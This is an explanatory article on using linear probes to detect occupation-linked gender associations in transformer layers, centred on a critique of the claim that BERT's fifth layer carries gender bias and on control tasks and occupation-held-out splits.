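# Linear Probes for Occupation-Linked Gender Information in Transformer Layers

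## What is a linear probe, and what counts as gender information about an occupation?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors without changing the network. In work on language models and gender, the probe receives the vector for a word such as "nurse", or for a pronoun in the same sentence, and predicts a gender label. Researchers usually fit one probe per layer and compare the accuracies. Some take high accuracy at a layer as a sign that the model links occupations with a gender there. On this basis, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) placed gender bias in the fifth layer of the language model BERT. The method dates from 2016 and is still in use. *LPASS* (2025) describes a probe after each layer as typical for large language models, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes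 Fail?* (2026) treats auditing for bias with a probe as a question of statistical power, meaning whether there is enough data to detect an association of a given strength.

### From a sentence to hidden states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The smaller of the two models in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. In the sentence "The engineer told the client that she would be late," the initial vector for "she" reflects only the token itself, its position and the text segment it belongs to, so it contains no information about the engineer.

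Each layer then replaces every token's vector with a new one of the same length, called the token's hidden state at that layer. If each of the ten words in the example is a single token, BERT's twelve layers produce 120 hidden states for them.

Information moves from token to token through a mechanism called attention. From the vector of each token, an attention head computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "she", the head multiplies the query of "she" with the key of every token in the sentence, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then converts these sums into positive weights that add up to one. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, write the step as

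α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l),  o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where i stands for "she" and j runs over all the tokens. If the weight on "engineer" is 0.6, the head's output for "she" contains 0.6 times the value vector of "engineer". BERT runs twelve such heads side by side in every layer, adds their combined output to the old vector, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. From then on the hidden state for "she" can carry information about engineers.

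Some attention heads often give their largest weight to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Clark and colleagues found that one head in BERT's fifth layer picked a correct earlier mention for 64% of pronouns, compared with 29% for a rule that always picks the nearest mention and 70% for a hand-written rule system. In the example sentence, though, "she" could refer to the engineer or the client, and the grammar doesn't determine which.

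The direction of attention also affects what a probe can detect. In BERT, each token can attend to words on both sides, whereas in GPT-type models it can attend only to earlier words. If "she" comes after "engineer" in a sentence, the hidden state for "she" can contain information about "engineer" in both kinds of model, but the hidden state for "engineer" can contain information about "she" only in BERT. A probe on the word "engineer" in BERT may therefore simply detect the pronoun.

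### The probe and the layer-by-layer procedure

For a label with two values, the probe is one line of arithmetic:

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If a hidden state had only two entries, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the weighted sum plus b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. If y = 1 means "female", the probe assigns that label a probability of about 82%. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, so the probe learns 768 weights and b, or 769 numbers in total. These numbers define a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, and the probe predicts "female" on one side and "male" on the other.

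Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool for image recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The comparison holds only if training a probe never changes the network. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution.

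Applied to gender and occupations, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect sentences and give each one a gender label.
2. Run them through the model and store the hidden state of a chosen token after the first layer.
3. Fit w and b on one part of these examples.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat with a fresh probe for every other layer, and plot accuracy against layer number.

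In step 2, a researcher can use the hidden state of the occupation word, that of the pronoun, or an average over the whole passage, and these vectors may not contain the same information. Step 4 needs a baseline that accounts for how common each label is. With equal numbers of both labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy, but if 70% of the examples are labeled "male", a probe that always answers "male" is right 70% of the time.

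The resulting curve shows how easily a flat boundary can separate the labels, not how much information a layer holds. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet in ResNet-50, an image network, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the network had rearranged existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. In a language model, the limit applies to a layer as a whole and not to the vector of one token. Attention can bring new information into the hidden state for "she" from elsewhere in the sentence. A rise in the curve can therefore mean that gender information has reached the token, or that information already there has become easier to separate.

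### Three things a gender label can mean

A probe learns whatever label the researcher supplies, and "gender" can refer to several different labels. In the sentence "The actress told the nurse that he would be late," the word "actress" means a woman by definition, which Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, calls lexical gender. The pronoun "he" gives the nurse's stated gender, which is male. The word "nurse" has no gender in its definition, but its occupation label is "female" because most nurses are women. That label describes the occupation as a whole, so it stays the same when a particular nurse is a man. Given the hidden state of "nurse" in this sentence, a probe trained on stated gender should therefore output "male", while a probe trained on occupation labels should output "female".

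Gender that is part of an occupation word's definition overlaps with gender stated in the text, since any text that contains "actress" also states that the person is a woman. Such words can inflate a measurement of stereotypes, because a classifier that separates "actress" from "waiter" has learned only the words' definitions. For this reason, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, left words such as "businesswoman" out of their ranking of occupations by gender.

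Occupations are usually labelled male or female according to whether the percentage of their workers who are women is below or above a cutoff. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, drew a list of 40 occupations from US labour statistics. In that list, women make up 2% of carpenters, 48% of salespeople, 52% of editors and 95% of secretaries. A 50% cutoff groups salespeople with carpenters and editors with secretaries, although salespeople and editors are only four points apart. The labels also depend on which cutoff is chosen. Women were 47% of all US workers in 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, and a cutoff at that level would label salespeople as female.

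A two-valued label also leaves some people out. Stańczak surveyed 304 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that most treat gender as binary. Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, collected transcripts from 168 YouTube creators, among them trans women, trans men and non-binary people, and trained probes to predict the speaker's gender identity. The models' vectors carried information about all five identities in the data, but to different extents, with the widest gap between cisgender women and non-binary speakers. This shows that a male–female probe can miss differences that the vectors contain, but the result has no direct bearing on occupations because the label describes the speaker, not a person in the text.

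### Where the sentences and labels come from

Two of the most common sentence sets were built to test coreference resolution, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. One is Winogender, which Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). It covers 60 occupations, with two sentence templates for each, two ways of naming a second person, and a female, male or neutral pronoun, which makes 720 sentences. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must refer to the paramedic. In the paired sentence, the ending changes to say that "she" was already dead, so the pronoun must refer to the passenger. A majority of crowd workers chose the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the 2018 paper's analysis for using pronouns as a proxy for social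 gender and for considering only "he" and "she".

Zhao and colleagues' WinoBias dataset has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations from their list, as in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake." In half of the sentences, the pronoun refers to an occupation held mostly by people of that gender, and half do the reverse. In some sentences, only the meaning shows which occupation the pronoun refers to, while others also contain grammatical clues.

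Templates are tidy but artificial, whereas *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) uses 397,340 real online biographies covering 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. It takes each person's gender from the pronouns in their biography, so the dataset supplies stated gender on a large scale. The paper warns that this binary reading "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions".

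Occupation labels mostly come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose annual tables give the percentage of women in each occupation. USAFacts reports that about 87% of registered nurses were women in 2025. The tables omit demographic figures for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. The Bureau also cautions that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with those of other years, because a government shutdown prevented the October survey.

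A bigger difficulty is that language models learn from text, not labour statistics. In the workforce figures Rudinger and colleagues used, 38.5% of managers were women, but only about 5% of mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.67. An occupation label therefore approximates the associations in a model's training text, more closely for some occupations than for others.

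### Two senses of bias

Researchers use "bias" to mean either an association inside a model or different treatment in its outputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the first sense when they argue that the vector for "nurse" suggests bias if it lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Probe accuracy also concerns associations inside a model, since it measures how well a classifier can predict a gender label from the hidden states.

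De-Arteaga and colleagues take the second. They trained classifiers to recognise a person's occupation from a biography and compared the true positive rates, meaning the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it correctly:

Gap(female, y) = TPR(female, y) − TPR(male, y)

If a classifier recognises 70 of 100 female surgeons and 85 of 100 male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −15 points. WinoBias also measures outputs. A coreference system fails the test if it links pronouns to occupations more accurately when the pairing fits the stereotype. The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher on stereotypical pairings, measured by F1, a combined score for missed and false links.

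Linear probes and behavioural experiments cannot replace each other. A probe can find a gender association in a hidden state even if the rest of the model never uses it, so testing whether the model acts on that information requires behavioural experiments.

### From word vectors to layers

Researchers studied gender in word vectors before BERT, using systems such as word2vec that gave each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projected occupation words onto the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" fell at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are. The projection is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes, except that the weights come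 from two chosen words rather than from training on labels. The team then combined ten such word pairs into a single gender direction and removed it from the vectors of all words that are not gendered by definition.

That did not remove the information. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender association before the treatment and trained a classifier to predict that association from the treated vectors of 1,000 of them. It was right for 88.88% of the other 4,000, compared with 98.25% when using untreated vectors. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so these results don't show how well a linear probe would have done. But they showed that a vector's gender information is not confined to one direction, which gave researchers a reason to train classifiers instead of relying on a direction fixed in advance.

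In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to ELMo, a model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They trained a classifier, again with curved boundaries, to predict from an occupation word's vector the gender stated by a pronoun or similar word elsewhere in the sentence. Its accuracy was 95.1% for men and 80.6% for women, but the test set had only 62 original sentences and their gender-swapped copies, so the difference amounts to about nine sentences. In a separate analysis that may matter more for probing, the team compared the vectors of occupation words in sentences that differed only in gender and found two main directions of variation. One separated male from female contexts, and the other separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". The vector of a single word therefore contained both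 the stated gender and the occupation's gender association, and a classifier trained on that vector could use either.

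## How was gender bias about occupations traced to BERT's fifth layer?

The fifth-layer result comes from a paper mainly about removing gender bias from BERT. In November 2024, Yarrabelly and colleagues proposed a way to retrain the model so that it relies less on associations between gender and occupation. To find where in the network those associations arise, they also trained a linear probe on each layer of ordinary BERT and of two retrained versions. The probing analysis takes up one paragraph and one plot.

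### The probing experiment

The team used sentences from Winogender, such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time." At each layer, they took the hidden state of the pronoun that refers to the occupation, here "she", and labelled it with the occupation's gender according to US labour statistics. The label for this sentence is therefore "male", whichever pronoun it contains.

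Winogender has a "he" version and a "she" version of every sentence. If the team used both, a probe that detects only the pronoun's gender would be right exactly half the time. A probe can do better only by using information from elsewhere in the sentence that has reached the pronoun's representation.

Accuracies tended to be high, and Yarrabelly and colleagues suspected that the hidden states had too many dimensions for a choice between two labels. With 768 numbers per example, a linear classifier can often fit labels that have little to do with what the model has learned. The researchers therefore used early stopping, which ends training before the classifier has fully fitted its data, "so that we can observe the difference between layers and models". Their conclusion thus rests on differences between layers measured in a setting they chose to show such differences.

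They concluded that ordinary BERT "incorporates gender bias in the fifth layer", while accuracy in the retrained versions fluctuates from layer to layer. This reading depends on a premise in the plot's caption, that better accuracy means more gender bias in the model. The text doesn't give the accuracy for any layer. It also leaves open whether accuracy peaks at the fifth layer or first rises there, and whether the layer count includes the initial vectors, which would shift the number by one.

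There is a simpler explanation for a rise at the fifth layer. The attention head that Clark and colleagues found linking pronouns to earlier mentions is also in that layer. If it passes information from "engineer" to "she", a probe can identify the sentence's occupation from that layer on. If the probe's training data included engineers, it can then output the label it learned for them. The curve would rise at the fifth layer even if BERT had no gender association with engineers.

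BERT's other layers also contain gender information. The 2020 paper *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* identified a separate gender direction in every layer, and removing these directions reduced bias in systems built on the model.

### How the team retrained BERT

BERT's developers originally trained it by hiding some words in a text and having it predict them from the rest. Yarrabelly and colleagues continued this training on a large collection of books, but restricted which words the model could use for each prediction. They divided the relevant words into gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and all other nouns, which they treated as gender-neutral. The model had to predict hidden gender-neutral nouns, such as "engineer", without using the gendered words in the sentence, and hidden gendered words without using the gender-neutral nouns. The team enforced this by blocking attention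 to the excluded words.

One version adds a penalty whenever the model predicts a hidden noun:

Loss_reg = Σ_i |f(x_i) − f(y_i)|

Here x_i and y_i are a male word and its female counterpart, and f is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. If "he" scores 5.2 and "she" scores 4.5 at the hidden noun's position, the pair adds 0.7 to the penalty. The penalty is zero only when the two words in every pair have equal scores.

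In another version, the model predicts gender instead of words. The team hid the gendered words and trained the model to predict the opposite gender from the context, so that neutral words would occur equally often with both genders.

The retraining did limited damage to the model's general abilities. With the penalty, BERT's score rose from 92.6 to 93.4 on a sentiment test and stayed at 91.3 on a question-answering test, but it fell from 57.6 to 54.1 on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

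The probe receives the hidden state of an unmasked pronoun, and none of these objectives directly penalises occupation information there. The retraining changes what BERT predicts for masked words, and it could succeed at that while leaving a probe's accuracy high.

### What changed in the model's behaviour

The most direct behavioural test hides the pronoun in a Winogender sentence and compares the probabilities BERT gives to "he" and "she". In the version with the penalty, each pronoun's share was close to 0.5 for most occupations. The team also hid the occupation instead and compared its probability after "he" and after "she". These probabilities were also more even in the retrained models than in ordinary BERT.

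However, equal shares can be misleading. The version trained on gender prediction gave "he" and "she" similar probabilities in a sentence about a doctor, but both were very low. Yarrabelly and colleagues suspect that the retraining removed the information BERT needs to predict any gendered pronoun. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their Winogender sentences can show that a system is biased, but a good result does not prove that it is unbiased.

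Word frequency is another complication. If "he" is more common than "she" in the training text, BERT may favour it after "engineer" partly for that reason. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, designed a score to avoid this problem. It compares two sentences that differ only in the words that indicate the group, for example "he" and "she". The procedure keeps those words visible, hides each of the shared words in turn, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

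score(S) = Σ_i log P(u_i | all other words in S)

where the u_i are the shared words. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total. A model with no preference would score 50.

Yarrabelly and colleagues applied it to WinoBias and scored the dataset's two sentence types separately. In Type 1 sentences, only meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to, while Type 2 sentences contain a grammatical clue, as in "The developer met the secretary and thanked her."

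| Model | Type 1, development set | Type 1, test set | Type 2, development set | Type 2, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 56.57 | 53.54 | 60.10 | 60.61 |
| Retrained, no penalty | 53.28 | 50.76 | 57.07 | 52.27 |
| Retrained, with penalty | 55.05 | 51.52 | 54.04 | 54.04 |
| Retrained on gender prediction | 46.97 | 50.25 | 54.28 | 52.53 |

The largest improvements are on the Type 2 test set, where the score fell from 60.61 to 54.04 with the penalty and to 52.27 without it. Nangia and colleagues count 396 pairs for each type, which fits the percentages in the table, so the drop to 54.04 is a change from 240 stereotyped choices to 214.

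With 396 independent pairs, a model with no preference would usually score between about 45 and 55. The true range is probably wider, because the same 40 occupations recur throughout WinoBias and the pairs are therefore not fully independent. On Type 2 sentences, ordinary BERT scores clearly outside the 45 to 55 range, while the retrained versions score inside it on the test set. On the Type 1 test set, ordinary BERT already scores inside the range, so there was little measurable bias to remove. The penalty's contribution is uncertain, because it improved the Type 2 score on the development set but worsened it on the test set.

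These results are reasonable evidence that retraining made BERT's predictions less stereotyped. They are weaker evidence that the probe's accuracy measures bias. If higher accuracy meant more bias, the probe should have been less accurate on the retrained models than on ordinary BERT, but Yarrabelly and colleagues report only that accuracy on the retrained models fluctuates. Perhaps these models still encode the association between gender and occupation but use it less. The probe may also be too noisy to detect the change.

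### What the initial vectors should show

One check on the probe needs no new method: fitting it to the pronouns' initial vectors, which contain no information about other words. If every occupation appears equally often with "he" and "she", the pronoun says nothing about the occupation label:

P(female label | "she") = P(female label | "he") = P(female label)

A probe on these initial vectors should therefore do no better than guessing, or about 50% if the two labels are equally common.

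A much higher figure would point to a flaw in the data. If the team had used "she" only with nurses and "he" only with engineers, the probe could reach 100% by detecting the pronoun. Word position, which BERT's initial vectors also contain, could cause a less obvious flaw. If only the sentence about the nurse had a pronoun in fourteenth place, a probe trained on its "he" version could learn to associate that position with "female". It could then label the "she" version correctly from the template, without having learned anything about nurses.

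Yarrabelly and colleagues mention no result for the initial vectors, so it is hard to know how much of the accuracy in later layers comes from information that attention brought to the pronoun.

Information about the occupation could also arrive well before the fifth layer. Clark and colleagues found that some heads in BERT's lower layers spread their attention widely, giving at most 10% to any single word, so their output is roughly a mixture of the whole sentence. A faint trace of "engineer" can therefore reach "she" in the first layer. A fully trained probe might detect it there, while a probe with early stopping might need a stronger signal. If so, the fifth layer would only be where the information becomes easy for a probe to learn.

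### Missing details

Yarrabelly and colleagues do not report how many occupations they used for the probe. Winogender has 60, but at most 240 of its 720 sentences are suitable, because half have a pronoun that refers to someone other than the worker and a third of the rest use a neutral pronoun. Each hidden state has 768 numbers, more than the number of suitable sentences. The four sentences about an occupation share a label and most of their words, so a probe will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. A test set with a fifth of the occupations would have 12, so a single occupation could change accuracy by about eight percentage points.

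The cutoff between "male" and "female" occupations is also missing, and the percentages used to assign those labels vary between datasets. Women make up 38.5% of managers in Winogender's statistics but 43% in those that Zhao and colleagues used for WinoBias, so a 40% cutoff would label managers "male" under the first and "female" under the second. A researcher might also leave out occupations near the middle, which would make the task easier and the accuracy harder to compare with other results.

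If the team divided the sentences into training and test data at random, sentences about engineers probably ended up in both, and the probe could score well by recognising the word "engineer". Holding out whole occupations for the test data would prevent this. If a probe trained on sentences about carpenters and secretaries then labelled sentences about engineers correctly, that would be much better evidence of a shared gender association.

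Control labels would help to show whether the rise in accuracy at the fifth layer reflects gender or the occupation's identity. The team could have assigned "male" and "female" to occupations at random, kept each occupation's label the same in all its sentences, and trained the probe again. If accuracy on the random labels also rose at the fifth layer, the rise would reflect information about which occupation the sentence mentions becoming available there. If accuracy rose only for the real labels, that would support the claim about gender. Yarrabelly and colleagues report no such comparison.

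They also give no error bars for the curve and do not say whether they repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a classifier's starting weights and the order of its examples. Elsewhere in the paper, they averaged a clustering test on older word vectors over 15 runs, with margins of up to 3.7 percentage points. Margins matter even more when the claim is about which of 12 layers stands out, because chance would put one layer on top even if the true accuracy were the same in all of them. The fluctuations in the retrained models might be such noise, in which case the curve for ordinary BERT probably contains it too.

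Measurements of gender bias can also depend on which trained copy of BERT is tested. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They then built coreference classifiers on each model and measured how closely the classifiers' pronoun preferences on Winogender followed labour statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, even though overall accuracy stayed close to 63%. Part of this variation came from training the classifiers, but much of it came from the BERT models themselves. One copy is therefore a weak basis for general claims about gender bias in BERT. The experiment did not compare layers, so it does not show whether the fifth layer would stand out less in another copy.

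Sellam and colleagues also showed that a small set of occupations can easily lead to overconfidence. They compared two methods of reducing bias and calculated a p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce the difference between them. The p-value was 0.005 when they considered only the variation between models, which would normally count as strong evidence. It rose to 0.132, too high to count as strong evidence, when they also allowed for the limited sample of 60 occupations.

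Finally, Yarrabelly and colleagues give neither their rule for stopping training nor a curve without early stopping. They might have stopped after a fixed number of steps, or when accuracy on separate validation data no longer improved, and the two rules can favour different layers. If the fifth layer still stood out after complete training, the finding would not depend on the stopping rule. If every layer reached about the same accuracy, the original plot would mainly show how quickly a classifier learns the labels from each layer.

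## Can a linear probe score well without finding a stereotype?

A linear probe can score well without finding a stereotype because every sentence about a given occupation has the same label. Someone with a list of Winogender's 60 occupations, each marked "male" or "female", could label every sentence correctly by looking up its occupation, even if the sentence has no gender words. The list contains no information about BERT. A linear probe can do much the same if it can identify the occupation from the hidden states and store a label for each one. How much it can store depends on its capacity, meaning how many different labellings of the data it can fit.

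### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

There are eight ways to sort three points on a sheet of paper into two groups. Unless the points lie on one line, a straight line can produce all eight. Four points allow 16 ways, of which a straight line can produce at most 14. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other.

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 covers any number of points N in any number of dimensions d. A probe's boundary need not pass through the origin, and for such boundaries *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives the count as

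C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Four points in two dimensions give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If N is no larger than d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, which is the number of all possible labellings. A flat boundary can therefore fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved the count by adding one point at a time. Any boundary that fits the old points puts the new one on some side, so every labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a suitable boundary can run exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then moves the point to either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, which leads to

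C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of at most 769 points. Winogender's 60 occupations are far below that limit, as are the 240 sentences that suit the fifth-layer experiment. With one hidden state per occupation, a probe can fit all 2^60 labellings, so perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence of a gender association. Beyond the limit, the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels declines slowly. Cover calculated that a linear classifier has an even chance of fitting random labels for twice as many examples as it has weights, or 1,538 examples for a probe on BERT.

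The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition and adds that if some coordinates have the same value for every input, the count still applies, but only with the remaining dimensions. If BERT's hidden states varied in just 100 dimensions, a probe could still fit any labelling of 60 occupations, but not every labelling of 240 sentences. The condition fails badly for the initial vectors of pronouns, because many are identical and no boundary can give identical points different labels.

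Fitting the training data does not guarantee success on new sentences. Cover showed that if there are no more training points than dimensions, any new point in general position can fall on either side, because one boundary that fits the training data puts it on the "male" side and another puts it on the "female" side. His analysis did not include the effect of training, which in practice tends to place the boundary midway between the two groups, so a new point usually gets the label of the training points near it. Sentences about plumbers are likely to have similar hidden states because they are about plumbers, so a probe can label a new one correctly without using any gender association.

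### Recognising the plumber

A random split by sentence almost always puts the same occupations in the training and test data. Each occupation has four sentences, so if a researcher picks a fifth of the 240 sentences for testing, the chance that a given test sentence shares its occupation with at least one training sentence is above 99%. The probe can then reuse the label it learned for "plumber", and its test accuracy can be high however the occupations are labelled, even at random.

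An occupation-held-out split, which keeps each occupation entirely in the training or the test data, removes this shortcut. With 60 occupations, a researcher can form ten groups of six, train on nine groups and test on the tenth, then repeat until each group has been the test group once. Each group should contain three "male" and three "female" occupations. Otherwise the label that is more common in the test group is rarer in the training data, which can push accuracy below 50%.

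Researchers who study relations between words call this problem lexical memorisation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) concerns classifiers that predict whether one word names a category containing another, as "animal" contains "cat". It used separate vocabularies for the training, test and validation data, because tuning a classifier's settings on a validation set that shares words with the training set favours memorising. The same applies to early stopping based on validation accuracy, so the validation data need their own occupations too.

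The strict split requires discarding examples that combine words from two sets. No Winogender sentences are lost, because they typically pair an occupation with someone like a customer. Each WinoBias sentence, however, has two occupations. If a fifth of the 40 occupations were in the test set and the pairings were random, about a third of the sentences would mix training and test occupations and have to be discarded.

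*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tested how much more accurate a part-of-speech probe is on words that appeared in its training data, using a model that translates Czech into English. It split the training sentences into two halves, trained the probe on one, and compared accuracy on words found only in that half with accuracy on words found only in the other. With 50 training sentences and one fixed vector per word, a linear probe was right for 98.5% of words from the half it was trained on and 74.3% of words from the other. With vectors that depend on context, the figures were 90.5% and 87.3%, and this gap disappeared with 30,000 training sentences.

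Winogender is closer to the small-data case. The gap could also be wider for occupations than for parts of speech. Parts of speech follow patterns that many words share, but a probe that finds no such pattern for gender can only memorise each occupation's label. The same paper cites an experiment by Bisazza and Tump in which probes accurately predicted even a random feature when the training and test data contained the same words.

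A probe can score well even on held-out occupations without using gender. Plumbers, carpenters and electricians all work on buildings, while nurses, hygienists and dietitians work in health care. A probe that had learned only to separate these fields would label many new occupations correctly. It would probably mislabel surgeons, who work in health care but are mostly men, so such exceptions are worth checking separately. Holding out templates, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* does, prevents a probe from memorising sentence patterns but doesn't by itself prevent it from memorising occupations.

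### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorising without changing the split. They trained each probe on a real task and again on a meaningless control task. The real task was to choose one of 45 part-of-speech tags for each word in a newspaper text. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was given the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence.

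The control task gave each word a random tag. These tags had roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, so guessing was about equally hard in both tasks. Grammatical information doesn't help in the control task, because a probe has to identify each word and recall its tag. The best achievable score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

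Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks that can draw curved boundaries. They trained both on 39,832 sentences, using hidden states from the first layer of ELMo. The table shows the part-of-speech results, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Settings | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
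| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | Limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Limited to 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
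| Two hidden layers | Limited to 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The probes scored almost the same on the real task. On the control task, the multilayer probes memorised random tags for nearly the whole vocabulary. The linear probe was more selective, but its control-task score of 71.2% still reflects a lot of memorising, and that task was far harder than storing one of two labels for 60 occupations.

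The team also tested probes that find the word that another word depends on grammatically, as "red" depends on "car" in "a red car". In the control task, each distinct word was randomly assigned one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative.

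### Ways to limit memorising

Hewitt and Liang restricted their probes in several ways. The most effective restriction for part of speech was making the probe compress each hidden state to ten numbers before choosing a tag. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also made part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. But for grammatical dependencies, the smaller training sets greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked well for dependencies. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 points, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

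Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time. It helped linear and bilinear probes, raising bilinear selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 points, but was unreliable for multilayer probes. The researchers also capped training steps at between 1,500 and 100,000. Early stopping had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity but helped the multilayer dependency probes.

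One of these methods, limiting the probe to ten dimensions, would change nothing for gender, because a linear probe with two possible answers already reduces the hidden state to a single number, w · h + b. Weight decay, dropout and smaller training sets can still be used. Yarrabelly and colleagues chose early stopping, but the part-of-speech results give little evidence that it protects against memorising.

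Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes for part of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain its slightly higher accuracy. The result for BERT's fifth layer could likewise arise because occupations are easier to recognize there.

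### Choosing random labels for occupations

Recent papers still use control tasks. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) ran them on BERT and on versions of a Llama model, and control accuracy was well below real accuracy in all five tasks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a multilayer probe at each layer. A negative difference indicates that the multilayer probe's extra capacity goes into spurious patterns. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which looks for the layers where psychological properties of words are easiest to read, uses selectivity instead of raw performance as its main measure.

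In a control task for occupations, each occupation must keep the same random label in every sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) omits this condition when it describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a task with two possible answers, its control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect. That check is sensible for its tasks, but shuffling Winogender's labels between sentences would make "plumber" "male" in some and "female" in others, leaving the probe no consistent label to memorise. Control accuracy would fall to about 50%, and a probe that merely recalls occupations would appear highly selective.

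*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a more suitable design. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for states from early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. Giving each occupation a random label would similarly test whether a probe can succeed by identifying the occupation. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Shuffling within each occupation would not change occupation labels, because all sentences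 about an occupation share the same label, but it could be useful for stated gender, which varies between those sentences.

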